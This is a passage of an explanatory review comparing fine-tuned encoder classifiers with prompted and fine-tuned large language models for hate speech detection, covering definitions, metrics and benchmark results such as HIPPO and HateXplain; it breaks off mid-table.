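# Hate speech and other nuanced social content: how reliably large language models detect it compared with fine-tuned classifiers

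## What counts as hate speech, and how do the two kinds of detector work?

Hate speech detection means using a computer to decide whether a piece of text attacks people for belonging to a group. Social media platforms use it to find posts that break their rules, and social scientists use it to measure how much hatred circulates and whom it targets. The earliest systems searched for words on a list. Later ones were classifiers, programs that learn to tell hateful posts from others using thousands of examples that people have labelled. Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs), the kind of general-purpose system behind ChatGPT, have been an alternative. An LLM can be given a post and a written instruction, and it answers whether the post is hateful.

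Researchers have compared large language models with fine-tuned classifiers many times but haven't agreed on which detects hate speech better. This is partly because the systems produce different kinds of output and researchers score them differently. Much of the disagreement also arises because researchers define hate speech differently.

### Hate, offence and insinuation

The United Kingdom, Canada and France prohibit hate speech, while the First Amendment protects it in the United States (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017, *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*). Platforms also write their own rules. Most research definitions nevertheless share a core idea, which *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) states as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of that group. The protected characteristics it lists include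 race, religion, national origin, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability and age.

Offensive language is rude or profane but does not attack anyone for a group identity. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that some authors use the term more broadly, for all harmful language including hate speech. This difference alone makes some results hard to compare. A personal attack targets an individual, for any reason or none.

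The Ruritanians are a fictional nationality used here as an example. "Ruritanians are vermin, send them all home" is hate speech, whereas "Who the hell parked across my drive, you absolute moron" is merely offensive. "Funny how the bicycles started vanishing the week the Ruritanians moved in" contains no rude words, but it implies that Ruritanians as a group are thieves. This is implicit hate, which works through stereotype, irony, code words or insinuation.

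A program that counts slurs gets many such cases wrong. It wrongly flags the news report ("The councillor called Ruritanians 'vermin' last night"), the rebuke ("Anyone who says 'ruri' should be ashamed") and the reclaimed word ("Third-generation ruri and proud of it"). It misses the bicycle example and the ironic "Oh good, more Ruritanians, just what the hospital queue needed".

Davidson and colleagues measured how common the first kind of error is. They collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced lexicon of hate speech, and had at least three people label each of about 25,000 tweets. By majority vote, only 5% of these tweets were hateful, 76% were offensive, and most of the rest were neither. A detector that flagged every tweet with a listed term as hate speech would therefore have been wrong about 95% of the time.

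Classifiers that learn from examples can still have this problem. Röttger and colleagues wrote pairs of short test posts with similar wording, one hateful and one harmless. Two classifiers of that period, both built on the language model BERT, were right only 27% and 33% of the time on posts that quoted hate in order to denounce it, evidently because they had learned to react to the quoted words.

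The best-known resource for the opposite error is the corpus from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), which contains tweets from American hate groups and their followers. It sorts implicitly hateful tweets into six types: grievance on behalf of a majority, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and veiled threats. Swear words appear in 3.2% of the hateful tweets in this corpus, compared with 69.8% in the data of Davidson and colleagues. This is partly because ElSherief and colleagues filtered out tweets with explicit keywords before labelling, but it also shows how differently two datasets can sample "hate", and why a detector that does well on one may do poorly on the other. *Cracking the Code* (2025) instead classifies disguised hate speech by technique, and finds irony, metaphor, puns, in-group slang, abbreviations and idioms in both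 Chinese and English data.

Definitions of hate speech that sound alike can still classify many posts differently. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labeled a random sample of one day's tweets and counted attacks on political groups as hate. HateCheck's list of protected characteristics does not include political affiliation. Political hate made up 66% of the hate found in the German sample, so a detector that followed HateCheck's definition would miss most of the hate in that sample, and each miss would count as an error.

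How researchers treat offensive posts matters as much. Many data sets have several labels, which researchers must merge to create a yes-or-no task. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) keeps only the hate label as positive and counts offensive posts as non-hate. If the positive class is "hateful or offensive" instead, the share of positives in Davidson and colleagues' data rises from 5% to about 81%. The task also becomes far easier, because detecting profanity is enough for most of it.

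### How a fine-tuned encoder classifies a post

The usual small classifier starts from an encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers but does not write text. The standard example is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), built at Google; RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later relatives. Google first trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding some of the words and training it to predict them from the context on both sides. This stage, called pre-training, teaches the network general patterns of English but not how to apply a hate speech policy. It learns that through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled posts.

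The finished classifier handles a new post as follows.

1. Software cuts the post into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, and places a special marker in front of them.
2. The tokens pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the smaller BERT). At each layer the network recomputes the numbers that represent each token in the light of all the other tokens, so that "vermin" in a rebuke can end up with different numbers from "vermin" in an insult.
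3. The numbers at the position of the opening marker, 768 of them in the smaller BERT, serve as a vector for the whole text.
4. A classification layer turns this vector into two raw scores, one for "hateful" and one for "not hateful". Each is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant.
5. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *a* is the raw score for hateful and *b* the score for not hateful, then the probability of hate is *p* = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.2, *p* is 0.73.
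6. The operator compares *p* with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 this post gets a flag; at 0.9 it does not.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) describes a classification layer with 768 × 2 weights and two constants, which add just 1,538 parameters to the roughly 110 million already in BERT. During fine-tuning, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss for each labelled post. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human label. If people called the post above hateful, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31; if they called it harmless, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The program then adjusts every parameter in both BERT and the new layer slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set a few times. Devlin and colleagues report that each of their own fine-tuning runs takes an hour or less on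 a single cloud processor.

Nobody gives the network a definition of hate speech during training. It learns what counts as hate from the labels, and it will also learn accidental patterns in the labelled posts. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) reports that a simpler kind of classifier associated *Diät*, the German word for a slimming diet, with hate, because the hateful training tweets had often complained about *Diätenerhöhung*, a pay rise for politicians. When a platform changes its policy, some of the old labels become wrong, so somebody has to relabel posts and train the network again.

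### How a prompted LLM does it

A prompted LLM receives the definition of hate speech in its input. The operator writes an instruction that contains the policy or a one-sentence summary of it, appends the post and asks for a label. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and a small program extracts the label. The method is called zero-shot if the instruction contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains a handful. Neither changes the model's parameters. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) say the main advantage is that a model that can take in a written policy does not need thousands of new labels each time the policy changes. However, the model also has a concept of hate speech learned in earlier training, which the written definition may not override.

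Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a typical set-up in *PersonaHate*. They give the model a one-sentence definition of hate speech, ask whether the text is hate speech, and tell it to answer only yes or no. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Their program takes the first word of the reply as the answer and records an abstention if it cannot interpret the reply.

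Prompting a large language model usually does not yield a usable score. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 zero-shot beside trained classifiers. They could plot each classifier's performance across a range of thresholds, but only a single point per language for GPT-5.1. With only a yes-or-no answer, an operator can't adjust the threshold or rank flagged posts so that moderators review the highest-scoring ones first.

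One workaround is to use the probability an LLM computes for each token, including "yes", though commercial services do not always reveal it. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on the other. When a calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The accuracy of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested it in 15 leading models, though not on hate speech, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The study's calibrated-random baseline scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.103, but several models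 did worse than the baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

Counting votes from several detectors is another way to get an adjustable threshold. Zhang and colleagues ran each post through four prompted LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B) and two dedicated moderation tools. They used 14,385 human-labelled posts from the HateXplain data set, after removing those that were offensive but not hateful. Requiring three votes out of six caught 96% of the hateful posts, and 68% of the flags were correct. Requiring five votes caught 79%, with 82% of flags correct, and requiring all six caught 31%, with 85% correct. The vote count therefore works as a score, but it has only seven levels and requires six queries per post.

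### Fine-tuning the large model

Developers can also train an LLM on labelled posts, a third option that makes the distinction between LLMs and fine-tuned classifiers less clear. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) rewrote 36 English data sets, about 650,000 examples, as questions and answers. A typical item presents the text, asks whether it belongs to a category such as "hateful", and gives "yes" or "no" as the correct reply. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to produce those replies, and named the result HIPPO. The loss is again cross-entropy, computed on the tokens of the answer. To save memory, they used a variant of LoRA, a technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

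A model trained this way still generates words, so unlike an encoder, it can give an answer that isn't one of the allowed labels. A version with 0.6 billion parameters, trained with the same recipe, often produced something other than "yes" or "no" and scored below chance on many tasks.

Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho (2025) list BERT among the LLMs in *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models*, so a claim that LLMs detect hate speech well may refer to a fine-tuned encoder, a prompted model or a fine-tuned LLM. These three need different amounts of labelled data, and evidence that one works well does not show that the others do.

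### Precision, recall and the averages built on them

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and that a detector flags 120 posts, of which 80 really are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks a set of posts that includes 100 hateful ones, and it flags 120 posts, 80 of them hateful. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 80/120 = 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, 80/100 = 0.80. It is easy to raise either one if the other is allowed to fall. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* gives the example of flagging every tweet that contains the word for "refugee", which would raise recall but lower precision, since many people discuss refugees without hatred.

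F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.73. For the "not hateful" class, precision is 860/880 and recall is 860/900, so F1 is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.85.

So the same detector scores 0.73 on F1 for hate but 0.85 on macro-F1, and the gap widens as hate gets rarer. When few posts are hateful, almost any detector that flags sparingly has an F1 near 1 on the harmless class, so its macro-F1 is close to halfway between 1 and its F1 on hate. Suppose 10 posts in 1,000 are hateful, and a detector flags 20 posts and catches 5 of the 10. Three quarters of its flags are wrong and it misses half the hate, so its F1 on hate is 0.33, but its macro-F1 is 0.66. Averages that give larger classes more weight can make a detector look even better. The classifier of Davidson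 and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hate class was 0.44 and its recall 0.61.

All these figures describe a detector at one threshold, whereas average precision describes its ranking over all thresholds. It is calculated by sorting the posts from highest score to lowest and averaging the precision at each hateful post. If the list runs hateful, harmless, hateful, harmless, harmless, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues chose it for HateDay because it suits rare classes. A random ordering scores roughly the prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, so an average precision of 0.10 would be worthless on the posts in the table but impressive where one post in a thousand is hateful. Precision also depends on prevalence, so results from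 a benchmark with plenty of hate are by themselves a poor guide to performance on a live platform.

### Better than what, on whose labels, for which use

The origin of the test posts matters as much as the metric. In an in-dataset test, researchers hold back some posts from the collection they trained on. In a cross-dataset test, the posts come from a collection not used in training, with its own platform, period and labelling instructions. Edman and colleagues tested HIPPO both ways. When they trained it on a portion of every data set, it averaged 70.3 out of 100 over 17 tasks, mostly measured in macro-F1. When they left out the training portion of the data set under test, the average fell to 56.4. The base model, prompted without this training, scored 50.4. So about 14 of the 20 points gained from training depended on including examples from the collection used for the test. Some of those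 points reflect better recognition of hate, but others reflect the annotators' conventions, such as where one team drew the line between an insult to a person and an attack on a group.

In an in-dataset test, a fine-tuned classifier has had thousands of examples from which to learn those habits, and a prompted LLM has had none. This comparison is fair for a platform that can train a classifier on a large stock of its own moderation decisions, but not for a researcher starting on a new topic or language. The result also depends on whose labels are treated as correct, since people often disagree about the same post, and on how old the models are. A classifier that beats a 2023 chatbot may not beat GPT-5.1, and an LLM that beats the original BERT may not beat a newer encoder.

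The best detector for one job may be the wrong one for another. If a platform deleted everything that the detector in the table flagged, it would remove 40 legitimate posts for every 80 hateful ones, which few users would accept. The same detector is useful for choosing 120 posts out of 1,000 for moderators to read. A social scientist who counted its flags would report that 12% of posts are hateful when the true figure is 10%, and would need to correct for that before comparing months or groups of users.

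## Which is more accurate on hate data sets the classifier was trained for?

Fine-tuned models usually label posts more accurately than prompted LLMs do when the test posts come from the same data set as the training posts. The margin ranges from less than one point to more than forty, and on a few tasks the prompted model does better. Much of the lead comes from learning how one team of annotators applied its labels. Gaining that lead takes from about a hundred to several thousand labelled posts, depending on the task and the measure.

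### Seventeen tasks from nine data sets

The broadest comparison is the HIPPO study of August 2026. Edman and colleagues chose nine of their 36 data sets for testing, mainly because each has a reproducible split between training and test posts. The nine data sets yield 17 tasks, of which 15 are classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is misogynous. Of the other two, one asks the model to rewrite a toxic post in neutral language, and the other asks it to copy out the toxic words.

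Edman and colleagues compared HIPPO with three alternatives on each task. The first was the same kind of 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned only on the training posts of the data set under test. The second was GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, prompted zero-shot. The third was the best result they could find in the literature. The table gives the average scores out of 100, mostly macro-F1, and adds Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning.

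| System | All 17 tasks | 15 classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HIPPO (all 36 data sets) | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuned on one data set | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Best published systems | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT5-mini, zero-shot | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The classification column is the fairer one for hate speech detection because it leaves out the two text-production tasks. GPT5-mini scored only 25.9 on one of these, copying out toxic words, which rewards selecting exactly the text annotators marked. Without the two tasks, the individually trained models' lead over GPT5-mini shrinks from about 13 points to about 10.

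These individually trained models are themselves LLMs, so their scores are weak evidence of how small encoders such as BERT perform. Encoders appear only among the best published systems, where they hold the record on 12 of the 15 classification tasks. On those 12 tasks, the encoders average 65.6 and GPT5-mini averages 58.1. The encoders are ahead on nine, though by only 0.1 points on one and 1.0 on another. The comparison somewhat favours the encoders, because a published record is the best of many attempts and half of these records belong to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models. GPT5-mini used a single, unoptimised prompt.

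Fine-tuning seems to matter more than the type of model. In *From BERT to Qwen*, a small student project, Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025) fine-tuned two encoders and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on the same balanced collection of hateful and harmless sentences. The Qwen model did slightly better than both encoders, while a Gemma model twice its size did poorly without fine-tuning. Making the fine-tuned model much larger also helps little. Edman and colleagues trained a version of HIPPO eight times as large, with 32 billion parameters, and the average over the 17 tasks rose only from 70.3 to 71.7.

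### The gap depends on what the labels mean

Results vary greatly from task to task, which the averages don't show. The next table compares GPT5-mini with the models that Edman and colleagues trained on one data set.

| Task | What the model decides | Fine-tuned | GPT5-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval A | offensive or not | 90.6 | 89.7 | +0.9 |
| AMI A | misogynous or not | 74.8 | 70.9 | +3.9 |
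| EDOS A | sexist or not | 85.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| EDOS B | which of four kinds of sexism | 65.5 | 41.9 | +23.6 |
| HateXplain | hateful, offensive or normal | 69.1 | 40.8 | +28.3 |
| HatEval B | targeted or not; aggressive or not | 77.8 | 35.0 | +42.8 |
| OffensEval B | targeted insult or not | 62.3 | 67.1 | −4.8 |
| HatEval A | hateful to women or immigrants, or not | 55.7 | 66.8 | −11.1 |

On OffensEval A, LLMs and fine-tuned classifiers perform almost equally well, probably because the annotators used "offensive" in roughly its everyday sense. LLMs learn that sense in pretraining, so training on thousands of labelled tweets gives a classifier little advantage.

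HateXplain is harder because the model has to separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. GPT5-mini scored 40.8, not far above the 33 or so expected from random guessing among three labels. The labels in EDOS B, a task on online sexism, are similarly hard to separate. They are threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion, and a sexist insult could easily count as either derogation or animosity. Fine-tuning gives a model many examples of how annotators chose between the two, while GPT5-mini was given only the names of the labels.

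One of the study's main limits is that Edman and colleagues prompted with those bare names and gave no definitions or annotation guidelines, because these weren't available for many of the data sets. They also ran GPT5-mini only at its default reasoning effort. The table therefore gives a low estimate of what prompting can achieve, especially on the fine-grained tasks, where definitions would help most. Adding worked examples does not look like an easy fix, since Edman and colleagues could not write a few-shot prompt for Qwen3-4B that performed as well as their zero-shot one.

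### Why the trained model lost on HatEval

HatEval A is the clearest reversal, probably because the training and test sets released by its organisers differ. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) reports that tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labelled as hate at different rates in the two sets. A model that has learned from the training set to treat a hashtag as a sign of hate will therefore make mistakes on the test set. The difference affects a prompted LLM less because it has not learned that association.

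Shubeli and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took BERT classifiers trained on other hate data sets and trained them further on HatEval tweets, using 2,000 human labels and additional labels generated by Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. They compared these classifiers with zero-shot Llama by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

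On tweets held out from HatEval's training set, BERT scored about 0.87 and Llama 0.80. On the official test set, Llama dropped to 0.76 and BERT to between 0.66 and 0.68, depending on which data set it had started from. In this respect, testing on the official split is more like a cross-dataset test than an in-dataset one, even though both sets of tweets come from HatEval.

HatEval A is therefore weak evidence that LLMs recognise hate better. It does show that a fine-tuned model can easily lose its advantage when the labelling or the mix of posts changes, as may happen on a live platform.

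The other two tasks on which GPT5-mini beat the individually trained model were OffensEval B and a similar task from a data set called HASOC. In both, the model must decide whether an insult has a target. The answer is yes for 88% of the training examples in OffensEval B and 85% in HASOC. A model trained on such data can do well in training by answering "targeted" nearly every time, but this lowers its macro-F1, which counts the rare class as much as the common one. This is a plausible explanation for GPT5-mini's better scores, though Edman and colleagues did not test it directly.

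### Where HIPPO's gain comes from

HIPPO lost an average of 14 points when Edman and colleagues left out the test data set's own training posts, but that average covers very different tasks. On the 15 classification tasks, it lost 13 of the roughly 19 points it had gained. The table shows five of these tasks.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on other data sets | Fine-tuned on all, including this one |
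|---|---|---|---|
| AMI A | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| OffensEval C | 43.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| HateXplain | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| EDOS B | 37.9 | 43.4 | 71.2 |
| HatEval B | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |

On AMI A, the misogyny task, almost 19 of the 21 points came from training on other data sets. Several of those cover sexism or hatred of women, and what the model learned from them evidently carried over. The same holds for OffensEval C, where the task is to classify the target of an insult as a person, a group or something else. A developer with a similar task might need few or no labels of their own.

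EDOS B is the opposite case, since only about 6 of the 33 points came from other data sets. On HatEval B, training on other data sets made the model slightly worse than no training, and then HatEval's own labels raised the score by 51 points. Edman and colleagues point to a difference in guidelines. Part of HatEval B asks whether a hateful tweet has a specific target, and under HatEval's rules only an individual counts, while other data sets, such as HASOC, count groups too. A fluent English reader who didn't know this rule would get many of these tweets wrong.

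Such extra points are useful to a platform that needs to separate attacks on individuals from attacks on groups, because the model has learned that distinction. They have no value outside a research team's own data if the rule is just that team's habit.

Fine-tuning also lowered scores on HatEval A and the two imbalanced tasks about targets, even though HIPPO's training data included posts from those data sets. On OffensEval B, for instance, HIPPO scored 66.2, while Qwen3-4B scored 72.8 without fine-tuning.

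HIPPO, which was trained on all 36 data sets together, still beat models trained on a single data set on 14 of the 17 tasks, by 2.3 points on average. Some of its largest gains were on tasks with overlapping categories. AMI's "discredit" and EDOS's "derogation" mean much the same thing, and a model trained on examples of both confuses each with neighbouring categories less often.

### What English training did to other languages

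HIPPO's training posts were all in English, but Qwen3-4B had been pre-trained on many languages. To test whether fine-tuning had helped or harmed performance in the other languages, Edman and colleagues kept the prompts in English but used posts in other languages. The tests included the German and Hindi parts of HASOC and versions of HateCheck in several languages.

The fully trained model did worse than untrained Qwen3-4B on both the ordinary classification tasks and HateCheck. Its HateCheck results were weakest in Arabic and Hindi and better in Chinese. It had particular trouble with slurs, which makes sense because slurs differ between languages and a model can't learn them from English examples. It was almost perfect on harmless posts in every language, but this may not reflect much understanding, because a model that answers "not hateful" whenever it fails to recognise anything would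 produce the same pattern.

Training on less data worked better. Edman and colleagues trained another version on only 1,000 examples from each data set. It roughly matched the untrained model on foreign-language classification and generally beat it on HateCheck. The full training run gave the best English scores but seems to have made the model too specialized in English.

### Newer models on HateXplain

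GPT5-mini was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger LLM might close the gap. The best recent evidence comes from *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), which tested several newer models on HateXplain's official test set of 1,924 posts in October 2026. Unlike Edman and colleagues, Iqbal and colleagues included a one-sentence description of every label.

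DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder fine-tuned on about 15,000 HateXplain posts, reached a macro-F1 of 0.703. The best zero-shot result was 0.514, from Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev doesn't write text; it returns a probability for each option the user lists. Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary open LLM, reached 0.487.

A much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each post with no pre-training, also beat every zero-shot model, scoring 0.645. It can't follow an argument or detect irony, so its success suggests that vocabulary alone predicts a good part of HateXplain's labels. It also suggests that the zero-shot models' labels reflected different standards from the annotators', since those models surely capture more of each post's meaning.

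Iqbal and colleagues also tested the same systems on requests to a digital assistant, where the model has to choose the user's intention from 18 or 19 options. Jev scored 0.978 and DeBERTa 0.980. The intentions have fairly clear boundaries, so a short description is enough to tell them apart. The boundary between hateful and offensive language is much less clear. On average, Jev and two similar models assigned the hate label a probability of 44% to 58%, although only 31% of HateXplain's posts carry that label.

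Fine-tuned models have barely improved on HateXplain either. The best published BERT system, from 2022, scored 69.9 on the same scale out of 100. HIPPO scored 69.5, its 32-billion-parameter version 70.8, and DeBERTa 70.3. These very different models may all score about 70 because the labels are too inconsistent for any model to predict much better.

Researchers have tested stronger LLMs on hate speech, but mostly against weaker classifiers. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with ready-made detectors, and Tonneau and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with classifiers that had no training on the data set under test. Neither comparison shows how these LLMs would do against a classifier fine-tuned on the same collection, so the size of the in-dataset gap for the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown. These models probably interpret irony and coded language better than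 GPT5-mini does, but they would still need a prompt specifying that HatEval excludes groups from its definition of a target.

Some zero-shot scores may also be too high. Most of these data sets have been public for years, so an LLM may have been trained on the test posts, or even their labels. Shubeli and colleagues checked this for OLMo, a family of LLMs with public training data, and found between a third and three fifths of the test posts from their three benchmarks in that data. This doesn't show that the models memorised any labels, but if they did, the true lead of an encoder over a zero-shot LLM would be larger than the reported one.

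### An early result and its flaws

The view that fine-tuned classifiers are much more accurate was already common before these studies. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared five types of encoder with GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus. The four tasks were to judge the tone of economic news, opinions on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, anger in German political texts, and party positions on the European Union. A fine-tuned encoder had the highest accuracy on every task, but none of the tasks involved hate speech.

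| Task | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted LLM | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Opinion on Kavanaugh | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Anger | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Position on the EU | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The three large gaps in this table are hard to trust. On anger, the LLMs answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 15% to 20% of the time, when a coin toss would be right half the time. A model that is wrong 85% of the time must be telling angry texts from calm ones but giving each the opposite label. Most likely, the two labels were swapped somewhere in the analysis. If so, the best LLM's true accuracy was about 85%, only four points below the best encoder.

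The prompts may explain much of the other two large gaps. The LLMs had to identify the stance of the Kavanaugh tweets, but the published prompt never mentions Kavanaugh or the nomination. For the EU task, 83% of the texts belonged to a middle category of criticising EU policies or demanding reform. The corresponding option in the prompt was apparently "Pro-Leave demands", which describes something else. The encoders could learn what the categories meant from labelled examples, but the LLMs had only these misleading instructions.

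The five-point gap on economic news is therefore the most credible of the four. The study's measurements of training set size are still useful. Bucher and Martini trained RoBERTa Large on 50 to 1,000 examples of each task and found that accuracy rose quickly at first, then began to level off between 200 and 500 examples.

### How many labels the lead costs

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) found that a classifier needs about 100 labelled examples on average to overtake a prompted LLM. This number rises by 100–200% on average when differences between repeated runs of the same method are taken into account.

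Fine-tuning results vary because the process involves chance. A different random selection of 100 training posts, or a different order, produces a different classifier. Few-shot prompting results also vary with the examples in the prompt. Pecher and colleagues therefore repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and most of the prompting experiments 20 times. They defined two break-even points.

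1. At the first, the average score of the fine-tuned model overtakes the average score of the prompted one.
2. At the second, the fine-tuned model's average minus one standard deviation overtakes the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation. A fine-tuned model is then likely to win even if its run is unlucky.

The table shows both points for the best model of each kind. The fine-tuned models were BERT and RoBERTa, and the prompted ones included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. "None" means the whole training set was not enough.

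| Task | Classes | Labels to beat zero-shot | Allowing for variance | Labels to beat few-shot | Allowing for variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Same meaning or not | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| Grammatical or not | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | none |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | none |
| News topic | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
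| Type of question | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| Intention of a request | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | none |
| Encyclopedia topic | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The average of 100 labels is a poor guide to any particular task. Against zero-shot prompting, tasks with many classes needed 30 or 40 labels and two-class tasks needed at least 350. None of the eight tasks is about hate, but hate speech detection is often a yes-or-no task, so it might also need hundreds of labels or more. Pecher and colleagues also used one prompt, developed on a single model, for all the LLMs. A better prompt or a newer LLM would raise the break-even points.

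On HateXplain's three-way hate speech task, Iqbal and colleagues found that DeBERTa overtook Jev after training on between 100 and 250 labelled posts, and the simple word-based classifier did so after between 500 and 1,000. Qwen3.5-4B, a fine-tuned LLM, was already 7 points ahead of Jev after 100. Iqbal and colleagues counted a model as ahead only when the 95% interval for its lead, which accounted for variation across training runs and test posts, was entirely above zero.

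These training sizes don't include all the labelled posts used. At every size, Iqbal and colleagues used another 1,921 labelled posts to choose the training settings and decide which saved version of the model to keep. A team starting from nothing would also have to label some posts for this purpose, or accept a less carefully chosen model.

Shubeli and colleagues got a very different result on the same data set. Their BERT classifier still did not outperform Llama 3 8B after training on 2,000 human labels from HateXplain, with no help from an LLM. On HatEval, it outperformed Llama after 600 or 1,000 labels, depending on its earlier training. BERT is a weaker encoder than DeBERTa-v3-large, which explains some of the difference, but the two teams also set different tasks. Shubeli and colleagues removed the posts that most annotators had labelled offensive, which eliminated the hardest distinction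 in HateXplain.

They also scored the models by ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold a model uses to separate hateful posts from harmless ones. This favours Llama, which labelled far too many HateXplain posts as hateful. Even among its most confident labels, 35% disagreed with the human labels, and 99% of these errors were false positives. Macro-F1 penalises such errors heavily, but ROC AUC doesn't as long as the truly hateful posts get even higher scores. It seems likely that a classifier can learn the annotators' threshold from a few hundred labels but needs thousands to rank posts as well as an LLM.

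An LLM can also reduce the number of human labels that a classifier needs. Shubeli and colleagues had Llama label a large pool of posts, kept the labels it was confident about and trained BERT on them together with some human labels. Averaged over six combinations of starting and target data sets, adding Llama's labels to 200 human labels raised BERT's ROC AUC from 0.765 to 0.865. With 2,000 human labels, the increase was only from 0.891 to 0.899.

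The best of these mixed methods overtook Llama itself after 200 to 800 human labels, again excluding HatEval's official test set. With 200 human labels, choosing posts on which BERT and Llama disagreed, or on which either was unsure, changed the average by less than 0.01 compared with picking posts at random. The choice of posts mattered more on HateXplain, where BERT overtook Llama after 800 labels if annotators labelled the posts Llama was least sure about, but needed 1,200 or 1,600 if the posts were random.

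## Which is more accurate on data sets and languages the classifier has not seen?

On data sets they have not seen, small fine-tuned classifiers lose most of their advantage, and prompted LLMs usually detect hate speech better. In English, the LLMs lead ready-made classifiers by a few points of F1. In other languages, the lead can exceed 40 points on short posts written to test particular abilities. Fine-tuned classifiers still beat most LLMs on some new topics, however. Many of the differences between detectors come from how hateful a post must be before each one flags it.

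### Thirteen detectors on four benchmarks

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared existing detectors without training them further. Four were encoders, and the rest were prompted LLMs. Two of the encoders were versions of Detoxify, trained on the Jigsaw collections of toxic comments. The other two were LFTW-RoBERTa, trained on hate speech data collected in four rounds, and Cardiff-RoBERTa, trained on 13 hate speech data sets.

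Two of the four benchmarks are HateXplain and the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. The third, Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), contains 39,565 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Its annotations form a severity score, which researchers convert into a yes-or-no label. The fourth, HateBenchSet, contains 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, written by LLMs and labelled by people. The table gives F1 on the hate class for each benchmark and the averages over all four.

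| Detector | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Average F1 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.9 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 | 63.7 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 74.4 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
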